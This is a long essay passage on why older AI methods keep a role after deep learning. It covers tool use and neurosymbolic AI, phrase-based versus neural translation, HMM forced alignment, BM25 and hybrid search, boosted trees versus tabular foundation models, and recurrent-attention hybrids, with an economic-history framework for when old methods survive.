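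There are two reasons to be careful about this conclusion. OpenAI has not said how it trained its model, and Lean may have supplied some of the reward, as it did for AlphaProof. Without that information, nobody can run or even estimate the ablation that matters, which is retraining the model without a proof checker. The distinction also blurs when a model writes Lean from the start, because the checker then helps to find the proof. One participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) described research groups teaching language models to write Lean directly, so that the model can check each step as it goes.

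This shift is much weaker outside mathematics. A SAT solver finds a schedule or proves that none exists, Zelkova finds the gap in a policy, and a navigation program finds the route. The proof of the hexagon theorem used symbolic methods for both search and verification. A SAT solver did the search in 2024, and another group then used Lean to verify the translation from points in a plane to clauses.

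### Did tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised pure neural networks, argued in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that leading models were getting past their limits by using symbolic tools such as code interpreters. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Marcus had recommended this approach for years, when many researchers expected larger networks to be enough, and he sees the models' use of symbolic tools as a vindication.

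When a language model is asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, it may write a one-line program. Other software runs the program in an interpreter, which does the arithmetic by applying exact rules to explicit symbols. The software then adds the result to the text that the model is reading, and the model continues its answer.

One can reply that a called tool is not an internal mechanism. A network that calls Python may be no better at exact reasoning on its own, just as using a calculator need not improve a person's mental arithmetic. Marcus has claimed that neural networks need help from symbolic systems to be reliable, and tool use is fair evidence for that. But in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he also claimed that a mind must itself carry out operations on variables, such as applying one rule to any number. Tool use is little evidence for this second claim, because someone who rejects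 built-in symbols might also have expected a network to work better with an outside calculator.

Marcus could answer that users care about the whole system, wherever its parts are. On that view AlphaGeometry is clearly neurosymbolic, because its designers set the loop in advance and every proof passes through the engine. A chatbot with an interpreter is a less clear case, since the model can call the tool or answer without it. The 2025 Olympiad models had no tools, so they count against any claim that hard proofs require them. Rosenbloom's wider definition would make even those models symbolic, but it gives Marcus little support, because under it any result would have vindicated him.

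Testing a system with and without its tools is more informative than arguing over what to call it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported scores of about 25 per cent without tools and about 39 per cent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The tools included web search, so some of this large gain came from looking things up.

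## What became of the statistical methods that deep learning displaced?

Deep learning also overtook methods that already learned from data. In the 2000s, researchers in translation, speech recognition and document search relied on statistical methods, which estimate probabilities or scores from counts and averages over many examples. Neural networks have since taken the lead in translation and speech recognition, while search uses them alongside an older method. In making predictions from tables, neural networks still compete with an older method. Recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network, lost the lead to transformers and have partly regained it.

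### Phrase-based translation

A phrase-based translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A program works out which words in each pair probably correspond, then extracts matching phrases and counts them. If "maison bleue" matches "blue house" in 90 of 100 cases, that translation gets a probability of 0.9. A separate language model, built by counting short sequences of words in English text, estimates how natural the result is. The system then searches for the English sentence e with the highest weighted sum:

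score(e) = λ₁ log P(phrases) + λ₂ log P(e) + λ₃ · reordering + …

Developers tune the weights λ on sentences with known translations. The language model uses only a few words at a time and the system translates each phrase separately, so a word near the start of a sentence has little influence on one near the end.

Neural translation uses one network to process the sentence and produce the translation, so the whole source sentence can influence every word. Its modern form dates from 2014, but it did not immediately replace older methods. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) explain in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that early neural systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Google's engineers split rare words into common pieces and adjusted the search to favour translations that covered the whole source. In side-by-side human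 comparisons, the neural system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one. Google ran this comparison itself, on isolated and simple sentences, but those conditions are unlikely to fully explain so large a gap.

Other groups saw smaller gains in the same year, measured with BLEU, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. BLEU counts how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation, penalises output that is too short, and runs from 0 to 100. *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16* (Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues, 2017) describes a very strong phrase-based system for Arabic that already included a neural component. A combination of eight neural translators beat that system by 2 BLEU points from Arabic into English, and by less from English into Arabic.

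For a short time, phrase-based and neural translation worked well together. *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (2016) describes neural models running inside a phrase-based search. From Russian into English, this hybrid beat the best purely neural system by 1.1 BLEU points. From English into Russian, the phrase-based part seemed to hold the neural models back, although human judges rated the hybrid on par with the purely neural systems. The combination didn't last, because neural translators kept improving and were much simpler to build without a phrase table.

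By 2025, researchers were comparing LLMs with dedicated neural translators and had mostly stopped including phrase-based systems. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey, finds the best LLMs about level with dedicated systems for widely used languages but far behind for languages with little data. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) agrees, but it relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better. *Enhancing Low-Resource Minority Language Translation with LLMs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that phrase-based systems can still beat neural ones when data are extremely scarce, but it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence that anyone still needs phrase-based systems.

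The measures and the data lasted much better than the translation systems. Google used BLEU to test the network that replaced its phrase-based system, and the 2025 survey includes results in chrF++, a related score that also compares short sequences of characters. These scores measure translation quality imperfectly. When Google's engineers trained their network directly to raise its BLEU score, it rose but human ratings did not.

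Neural translators learned from parallel corpora, as statistical ones had, and LLMs can now use these corpora as a source of examples. Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, has few translated sentences. One study found that a corpus of fewer than 13,000 sentence pairs is too small to train an acceptable neural translator. *Compensating for Data with Reasoning* (2025) therefore tests ways of prompting an LLM to translate Ladin, with collections of parallel sentences available for retrieval.

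### Hidden Markov models and the timing of speech

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as a sequence of hidden states that produce the sounds in a recording. The software cuts the recording into frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds. Each phone, a speech sound such as the "k" in "cat", usually has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. If the speaker passes through states s₁, s₂, … and the frames contain sounds x₁, x₂, …, the probability of that path and those sounds is the product, over all frames t, of:

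P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | sₜ)

The first factor is the chance of staying in a state or moving to the next. The second is the chance of hearing that sound in that state, which older systems estimated with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path by going through the frames in order and keeping only the best way of reaching each state. Database planners save work in the same way.

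Neural networks first took over just one factor. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from four speech groups described how a deep network could replace the Gaussian mixture. The network estimates the probability of each state given the sound, and Bayes' rule converts this into the quantity the HMM needs:

P(x | s) is proportional to P(s | x) / P(s)

At this stage the system was only partly neural, and the HMM still handled the order and timing of the sounds.

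End-to-end systems then removed the HMM, learning to turn a recording directly into characters or pieces of words. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, learned from 680,000 hours of speech. Rousso, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *Tradition or Innovation* that modern end-to-end systems make fewer word errors than any HMM-based recogniser, so the HMM has clearly been superseded for transcription.

Hidden Markov models (HMMs) with Gaussian mixtures still lead in forced alignment, which means finding when each word or phone in a known transcript begins and ends. Phoneticians need this to measure, for example, how long speakers hold a vowel, and by some estimates software aligns speech 200 to 400 times faster than people do. The best-known tool, the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), uses these models with no neural network in its acoustic model. It looks up each word's pronunciation, joins the HMM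 states of the phones in order, and uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely path through those states for the recording. It places a boundary wherever the path moves from one phone to the next.

Rousso and colleagues compared MFA with WhisperX, an aligner built around Whisper, and with MMS, a neural model that covers 1,107 languages. They used only the words that each neural system had recognised correctly. On TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud, MFA placed 41.6 per cent of word endings within 10 milliseconds of the hand-marked position, compared with 22.4 per cent for WhisperX and 18.6 per cent for MMS. With a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, all three scored between 94 and 98 per cent, so MFA's advantage matters mainly to people who need fine timing. On conversations that ran for minutes without a break, MFA's alignment sometimes drifted badly, and its average error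 was higher than that of MMS, though its median error was lower.

McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, repeated the test with a newer version of MFA and more rivals. They give these average errors for the start of a word, in milliseconds:

| Aligner | Kind | Read speech (TIMIT) | Conversation (Buckeye) |
|---|---|---|---|
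| MFA 3.0 | HMM | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| MAUS | HMM | 17.9 | 32.8 |
| MAPS | Neural, built for alignment | 18.9 | 54.4 |
| Charsiu | Neural, built for alignment | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| MMS | Neural recogniser | 43.1 | 49.5 |
| NeMo | Neural recogniser | 78.2 | 88.6 |
| WhisperX | Neural recogniser | 110.0 | 110.9 |

McAuliffe and colleagues develop MFA, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they report that MAUS and MAPS beat it on read speech. They think the MAPS result is inflated because its developers trained it on TIMIT. Measuring accuracy at word starts also puts the neural recognisers at a disadvantage, since they leave gaps between words and do better on word endings. However, McAuliffe and colleagues say the neural recognisers still do not beat the HMM systems when word endings are used instead.

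The neural recognisers do badly because of how they are trained. Many use a method called CTC, which adds up the probabilities of every possible timing of the correct text, so the network gets full credit for the right words even if it places them slightly too early or too late. The results for MAPS suggest that a network built for alignment can come close, at least on the kind of speech it was trained on.

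The old method is also still improving. On TIMIT, the average error for phone boundaries fell from 16.4 milliseconds in version 1.0 of MFA to 12.1 in version 3.0, although both versions' English models were trained on the same recordings. MFA can also now use a rival, WhisperX, to transcribe recordings that have no transcript, before working out the timing itself. Some projects use an aligner that isn't an HMM. *UniCoM* (2025), a program that generates speech mixing two languages, uses MMS rather than a Whisper-based aligner because MMS is small and fast.

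### BM25 in document search

BM25 is a formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Researchers in London developed it in the early 1990s from a probabilistic theory of search. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) uses it in this form, where the sum runs over the words t of the query:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L̄))

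Here f is the number of times the word t occurs in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average document length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain t. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the effect of repeating t levels off, and b controls the penalty for long documents.

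Suppose somebody searches 10,000 documents for "kettle warranty". "Kettle" occurs in 100 of them and "warranty" in 1,000, so their IDF values are about 4.6 and 2.3. Take k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the settings in *CoverSynth* (2026):

- A document of average length contains "kettle" three times and "warranty" once. "Kettle" contributes 4.6 × (3 × 1.9) / (3 + 0.9) ≈ 6.7, and "warranty" contributes 2.3 × 1.9 / 1.9 = 2.3. The total is 9.0.
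- A document twice as long contains "warranty" ten times but never mentions kettles. It scores 2.3 × (10 × 1.9) / (10 + 1.26) ≈ 3.9.

The second document has more matching words but ranks lower, because repetition cannot raise a word's contribution above 1.9 times its IDF. BM25 needs no training, and an index of which documents contain each word makes it very fast. But it misses a document that says "guarantee" instead of "warranty".

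Dense retrieval addresses this problem by using a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers. The program then ranks documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. If the network has been trained to represent "guarantee" and "warranty" as close in meaning, the two words will have similar lists.

BM25 was still a robust baseline in 2021. *BEIR* (2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets, without first training them on those datasets, and found that dense systems often failed to beat BM25. Two other kinds of neural system did best on average but required more computation. Reranking systems use a network to read the query together with each promising document, and late-interaction systems compare the query and the document word by word.

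Dense models have improved a lot since. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On TREC-COVID, a set of searches about the coronavirus, BM25 scored 0.656 and Qwen3-Embedding, a dense model from 2025, scored 0.892. A Python version of BM25 scored only 0.459 on the same searches, so using it as the baseline would have greatly overstated the progress since BM25, much as the AlphaGeometry comparison understated Wu's method.

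Many search systems now run both methods and merge their rankings. A popular way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document 1 / (60 + r) points for rank r in a list and adds its points across lists. A document that comes second in one list and fifth in the other gets 1/62 + 1/65 ≈ 0.032. It ranks above a document that comes first in one list but is missing from the other, which gets 1/61 ≈ 0.016.

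*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes it as a persistent finding that such hybrids do better than either method alone. Other recent results are more mixed:

- In patent search, *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) found that adding BM25 improved all five dense models tested, but only modestly. For four of the five, the best weighting was 70 per cent dense.
- On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) found that BM25 raised one middling model from 14.2 to 19.1 and another from 18.3 to 23.1, on a scale of 100. It made some of the strongest models worse, because it promoted documents that shared words with the query but were not relevant.
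- On French PDFs, *Page-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for EvalLLM 2026* (2026) found BM25 strong and dense retrieval weak. Simply merging the two did worse than BM25 alone, and the system improved only after its developers added reranking and split up complex queries.

These results fit a pattern in which merging helps when the two methods are about equally good and hurts when one is much worse. Three studies on different tasks cannot establish that pattern, but they show that adding BM25 does not always improve results.

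LLMs have created new uses for BM25. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the model's input, so that the model can use facts it never learned in training. The assistant for drone regulations searches with both BM25 and a dense model. Its developers chose not to reduce words to their stems, so that they could see exactly which words had matched. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) uses the same combination to find tools for an LLM agent. When a company has connected many programs to an agent, the system searches their names, parameters and descriptions for those that suit the task.

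### Boosted trees and foundation models for tables

Much of the data in business and medicine is tabular, with one row for each customer or patient and one column for each fact. For many years the usual way to make predictions from such data has been gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a row, such as whether the customer is over 40, and gives a number at the end. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each of which corrects the errors of those before it:

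new prediction = old prediction + η × (output of a tree fitted to the remaining errors)

Suppose a program predicts delivery times and starts with the average, 30 minutes. In the first tree, orders from more than five kilometres away take 15 minutes longer than predicted. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the program raises its prediction for those orders by only 1.5 minutes, to 31.5, and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. Small steps make the program less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Popular versions of gradient boosting include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

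Deep learning overtook other methods for images, sound and text, but not for tables. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models with deep learning on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows. The tree-based models performed better, even without counting their greater speed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) cites two more studies from the same period that also found tree-based models better in most cases.

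The strongest challenge has come from tabular foundation models, which use a method taken from LLMs. A company with a table of past customers normally has to train a new model on it. TabPFN, the best known of the tabular foundation models, is a transformer already trained on a huge number of artificial tables. It reads the company's table with the known outcomes, then the new rows, and predicts their outcomes without any change to its weights. A 2025 paper in *Nature* reported that TabPFN beat boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the size at which trees had won three years earlier.

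*TabArena* (2025) made a broader comparison. It examined 1,053 available datasets and kept only the 51 judged representative of real problems. It then tested 16 models in about 25 million runs, which took some 15 years of computing time. Two ordinary neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, matched or outperformed boosted trees, as did the foundation models on small tables.

How models rank depends partly on how they are compared. *Position* (2026) notes a key finding of TabArena, that a model reaches its full potential only if the user combines several versions of it, each with different settings. An earlier study that used one version of each model could therefore have ranked them differently. TabArena's overall ranking also depends most on tasks with two possible outcomes, because it has 30 of these, compared with 8 that have more than two outcomes and 13 in which the model predicts a number.

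The newest foundation models can handle larger tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), its developers' own report, claims a new best trade-off between accuracy and computation on TabArena and very strong results on the benchmark's 15 largest datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 rows. Competing models also keep appearing. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists seven foundation models on TabArena, about as many as the tree-based models, and *TabFM* (2026) introduced another in September.

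Boosted trees may still be the better choice in many cases despite these results. TabArena has no table with more than 100,000 rows, while a bank or an online shop may have many millions. It also tests only cases where new rows resemble the old ones, but in practice they often differ, for instance when fraudsters change their methods. To make predictions, a foundation model has to process the old table as well as the new rows, whereas trained trees need only a few comparisons each and run on any ordinary processor.

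Developers may also be able to combine the accuracy of tabular foundation models with the speed of boosted trees. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training boosted trees to imitate a foundation model, so that the trees can run without a graphics processor. Stockfish's small network learns from Leela's larger one for a similar reason. If this approach works well, boosted trees could stay in use even after foundation models become more accurate.

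### How recurrent networks returned

A recurrent neural network reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state, a fixed-size block of numbers. Google's 2016 translation system was a recurrent network. Transformers displaced recurrent networks soon after, first in translation and then in language modelling generally. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas the recurrent networks of the time had to finish each token before starting the next.

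The transformer's disadvantage is the cost of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the earlier ones. The first token has only itself to look at, the second has two tokens and the nth has n. The total number of comparisons is:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million, so the work grows a hundredfold when the text is ten times as long. A recurrent network does the same amount of work for every token, so its total work would grow only tenfold.

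Attention layers and recurrent layers also differ in how much memory they need. While generating text, a transformer has to store numbers for every earlier token in every attention layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, standard attention needs 512 mebibytes per layer and a memory-saving version needs 128. Their recurrent layer needs about 1 mebibyte, however long the text is.

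But a recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so the network may lose a telephone number that it read 20,000 tokens ago, while a transformer can use attention to look it up. Several recent LLMs therefore use mostly recurrent layers, with an attention layer at intervals.

Their recurrent layers are not the ones of 2016. A common type, Gated DeltaNet, treats the state S as a memory that stores values under keys. For each token, the network computes a key k, a value v, and two numbers between 0 and 1, called α and β. It first fades the whole memory by multiplying it by α, then looks up what is stored under k, and corrects it:

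new S = αS + β · k · (v − stored value)ᵀ

For example, if the memory returns 4 for a key, the new value is 10 and β is 0.5, the memory then returns 7 for that key. This is the error-correcting rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, but the network applies it to its own memory as it reads. The old state enters the formula only through multiplication and addition, so software can process many steps together during training. This removes most of the speed disadvantage that made earlier recurrent networks uncompetitive.

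In some respects such layers can do more than attention. In one version, the update can swap two entries of the memory when α and β are close to 1. A network needs to make such swaps to track shuffled cups, the problem that a single-pass transformer probably cannot solve once the series of swaps is long enough. Merrill and colleagues prove that a network with both kinds of layer can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither kind can solve alone.

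The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid to test the idea at scale. The model has seven billion parameters and is nearly the same as the institute's transformer Olmo 3, except that it has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. It was somewhat worse at code after the first stage of training but mostly caught up later.

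On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that 14-point gain came from a different method of extending the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so a fair estimate of what recurrence added is 6 points. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 3 points lower than Olmo 3.

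Alibaba's Qwen team uses the same ratio in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three smaller models that the team trained. The model with attention in every layer averaged 49.9 per cent on nine benchmarks, and one with three recurrent layers to each attention layer averaged 53.8. A third model, which replaced the recurrent layers with attention limited to the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2. Restricting most of the attention thus accounted for about a third of the improvement, and recurrence accounted for the rest. Each model was trained on 480 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a leading model is trained on, so the gap might narrow with more training.

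There is some evidence for why developers choose three to one. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that general language ability hardly depended on the ratio. Recall of details from long texts improved as the share of attention layers rose, and in most designs it matched a full transformer at about three to one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) relates a similar test by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text:

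| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The differences are small, and the main advantage of three to one over one to one is that it needs half as many attention layers. *What Broke & Why* adds that three teams arrived at this ratio independently, which is doubtful. Merrill and colleagues knew of the earlier hybrids from Qwen and Moonshot, and they replaced exactly the three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers that already used short-range attention, which needs less compute.

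*What Broke & Why* also cites an ablation in which removing the recurrent layers multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. Damage on that scale suggests that nobody retrained the model after the removal, so the figures mainly show how much the remaining layers had come to depend on the missing ones, rather than how important recurrence is. The ratio test is much better evidence because it involved training a separate model for each design. In that test, the model without any recurrent layers was only about 2 per cent worse.

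Hybrids of recurrence and attention have now reached the largest scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 are recurrent. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* identifies the other 24 as attention layers, placed at every fourth layer and at the end. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* ranks the model just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. A model can therefore come close to the leaders with attention in only about a quarter of its layers, though this does not show how much recurrence helped. Moonshot calls the recurrent layers "Kimi Delta Attention", so a reader could easily miss that recurrence has returned.

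NVIDIA uses recurrence mainly for speed. Its Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of layers of Mamba-2 (another modern recurrent design) and of specialised subnetworks, with only a few attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest of them, with 550 billion parameters, produced text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, at similar accuracy. It was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). This smaller advantage would be expected if recurrence accounts for much of the speed. But NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the others, and the models differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

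MiniMax, a prominent Chinese developer, tried mixed designs but went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model. When users asked why, MiniMax (2025) explained that more efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company had tested both recurrent-style layers and short-range attention, and that at larger scale both damaged the model's ability to connect clues from different parts of a long document. These results conflict with those from Qwen and the Allen Institute. The conflict may be partly because MiniMax tested an older type of recurrent layer than Gated DeltaNet. Most published comparisons also use models far smaller than M2.

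For its next model, MiniMax chose sparse attention, in which a quick first pass selects the most relevant earlier tokens and full attention is applied only to those. This also reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it keeps every token available. The two approaches can be combined, as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose developers switched the remaining attention layers to sparse attention late in training and kept the recurrent layers.

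## What decides whether an old method keeps a role?

An old method tends to keep a role if it does something the new one cannot yet do as well for the same cost. That is close to a truism, so a useful explanation has to name features that people could check in advance. The six obvious candidates are a different job, a guarantee, a low cost per decision, a shortage of data for the new method, knowledge that training cannot absorb, and a large installed base. The first two fit the earlier cases best, but neither accounts for all of them.

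### The keep-or-remove rule

A rational maintainer keeps a component c of a system S as long as:

V(S) − V(S without c, retuned) > computation + upkeep + lost simplicity

An ablation measures the left side. If both versions get the same computing budget, as in chess tests with fixed thinking time, the result already accounts for the computation the method uses, so the maintainer should not subtract it again. The other drawbacks are harder to compare with the gain, because nobody knows how many Elo points would justify maintaining a thousand lines of code.

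Economic historians value technologies in the same way. Edgerton (2008) argues in *The Shock of the Old* that a technology's importance is the difference between using it and using the best alternative. His main example is Robert Fogel's study of American railways. Fogel compared railways with canals and wagons rather than with no transport, and estimated that they added less than 5 per cent to output in 1890, so without them the economy would have reached the same output a year or two later. Paper clips are everywhere, but they matter little because pins and staples do nearly the same job. Edgerton grants that such counterfactuals are unsatisfactory, but he thinks any claim about a technology's importance already contains one.

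Stockfish's old evaluation shows how a component can lose value without changing. As part of the 2020 hybrid, it added about 20 Elo. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) work out at 18 Elo in short games and 11 in longer ones. Both figures are probably a little high, because the tests stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. By 2023 the gain was about 2 Elo. The developers had frozen the formula while the network improved, so the gap between the two grew from about 93 Elo to about 250, a figure *SF wiki exploration* quotes from Stockfish's documentation. As the network improved, a quick, rough score was preferable in fewer positions.

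Stockfish's developers also have a working version of the rule for small removals. They use a sequential probability ratio test, which goes on adding games until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. For a change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1747* (2025), which removed a limit from one of the engine's formulas, the hypotheses were a gain of 0.25 Elo and a loss of 1.75. The test calculates:

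LLR = log [P(results if +0.25) / P(results if −1.75)]

It accepts the removal when this number reaches about 2.94, meaning the results are 19 times as likely under the small gain as under the loss. The removal passed after 99,840 games. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, explains that the test shows only which hypothesis is closer to the truth, not the exact difference. Removals that weaken the engine by less than about 0.75 Elo, the midpoint between the two hypotheses, will pass more often than they fail.

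Removing the old evaluation would probably have failed such a test. The developers accepted a larger loss than usual because the formula was a quarter of their code, whereas an ordinary simplification removes a line or a variable. syzygy applied the same reasoning to an option that weakens Stockfish to a chosen rating. He thought the option could go too, but saw less reason to remove it because it needed little code or maintenance.

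An average can also hide the value of a backup. Edgerton calls backups reserve technologies, and his examples include candles in houses with electric light and hand-powered steering gear on ships. If the main system fails with probability p, and the backup would then prevent a loss L, the backup is worth p × L, even if no one uses it for years. As main systems become more reliable, p falls, and people in rich countries now keep fewer such reserves.

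### A different job or the same job done worse

Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, distinguish two ways for a firm to stay with an old technology. It can race, by improving the old technology enough to hold off the new one, or it can retreat to users who want something the new technology doesn't offer. Retreat is possible because the new technology's arrival reveals differences among users that hardly mattered before.

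*Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) repeats two of their examples. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because their low-powered signals work better around medical equipment and interfere with it less, and many audiophiles prefer vinyl records. These examples show how a retreat can work, but not how often one succeeds.

Newer methods replaced hidden Markov models for transcribing speech, but people still use them to find when each word is spoken in a recording. BM25 also kept a narrower role in document search, for users who need to match exact words.

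A method can also seem to improve because users with the hardest cases have left it. Suppose an aligner has an average error of 20 milliseconds for users with clean recordings and 80 for an equal number of users with noisy ones. If everyone with noisy recordings switches to a rival, the average error among the remaining users falls from 50 to 20, even though the program hasn't changed. The Montreal Forced Aligner's developers tested each version on the same recordings, which shows that its progress was real.

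Whether two methods do the same job can depend on how narrowly the job is described, and doing a different job protects an old method only until somebody adapts the new one to do it. Stockfish's formula and its network both scored positions, but only the formula was good at scoring lopsided positions quickly, until the developers built a small network for that.

### Guarantees

Solvers and endgame tablebases stay useful because they give exact answers, and high accuracy is no substitute for that guarantee. A network that judged access policies correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would still make a million mistakes in a billion queries.

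Following rules exactly is useful only if the rules are right. It was hard to ensure that XCON's rules were right, but in tax the statute defines the right answer.

### Cost per decision and scarce data

A method that needs little computation has an advantage where a system makes huge numbers of decisions or has to run on ordinary processors. BM25 and boosted trees benefit from this. The old chess evaluation also needed little computation, but engineers can often reduce the computation a new method needs by building a smaller version of it, as Stockfish's developers did.

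A shortage of examples for a task protects an old method only until someone finds or makes related examples. Older methods should need less data because people have already built some knowledge into them, and BM25 fits this expectation. On tables, however, foundation models trained on artificial data beat boosted trees on the smaller datasets first.

### Knowledge that training can absorb

An old method is easier to replace if people can run it as often as they like, because they can use its answers to train its successor. Once Stockfish's first networks had learned from the hand-written formula's scores, the developers no longer needed the formula for most of the knowledge it contained.

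Search is harder to absorb, since even chess networks that learned from search play much better when they can still use it. A network could learn to guess whether a set of clauses has a solution, but its guess would not be a proof. Absorbing an old method therefore removes the need for it only where an approximation is good enough. Even then, people may need it again when the task changes and the training data are out of date.

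### Installed base and the hardware lottery

A method's installed base is the equipment, software, skills and customers that depend on it. In *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution*, Adner and Kapoor argue that how fast a new technology replaces an old one depends both on the two technologies and on the components and complementary products around each.

Expectations matter too. In the late nineteenth century, alternating current was better than direct current in only some respects. Edgerton argues that people chose alternating current because they believed it would be better in the long run, and that this belief became self-fulfilling. But direct current kept a niche in underwater transmission, including the first electricity links between Britain and France.

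In AI the most important equipment is the computer chip. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before neural networks succeeded. They need enormous numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time, but ordinary processors were built to carry out varied instructions in sequence. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, happened to suit the work. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

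Hooker finds a similar effect in software. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn until the 1990s, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Her more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for standard neural networks.

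The cat experiments are good evidence that hardware can enormously change the cost of trying an idea. They cannot show how much of the delay in neural networks was due to hardware, because researchers had also lacked money and, until the 1980s, a good way to train hidden units. Capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Hooker acknowledges that there are few cases and that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

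Researchers can also change a method to fit the machines, as they did with recurrent networks and NNUE. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends going further and writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would help create a market for those chips. But according to Hooker, developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have paying users.

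### Hybrids and late improvements

Many old methods are combined with their successor in a hybrid for a time. The best evidence on the effects of these hybrids comes from makers of carburettors, the devices that mixed fuel with air in car engines until electronic fuel injection replaced them in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some firms built products that combined both technologies.

Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, studied the whole population of carburettor makers and found that building hybrids had two benefits. Firms used what they learned from fuel injection to improve their existing products ("spillback"), and those with better hybrids later made better fuel-injection systems ("spillforward"). *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, a later study covering 1979 to 1992, found that improving carburettors or building hybrids helped many firms survive but only postponed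 the replacement of carburettors.

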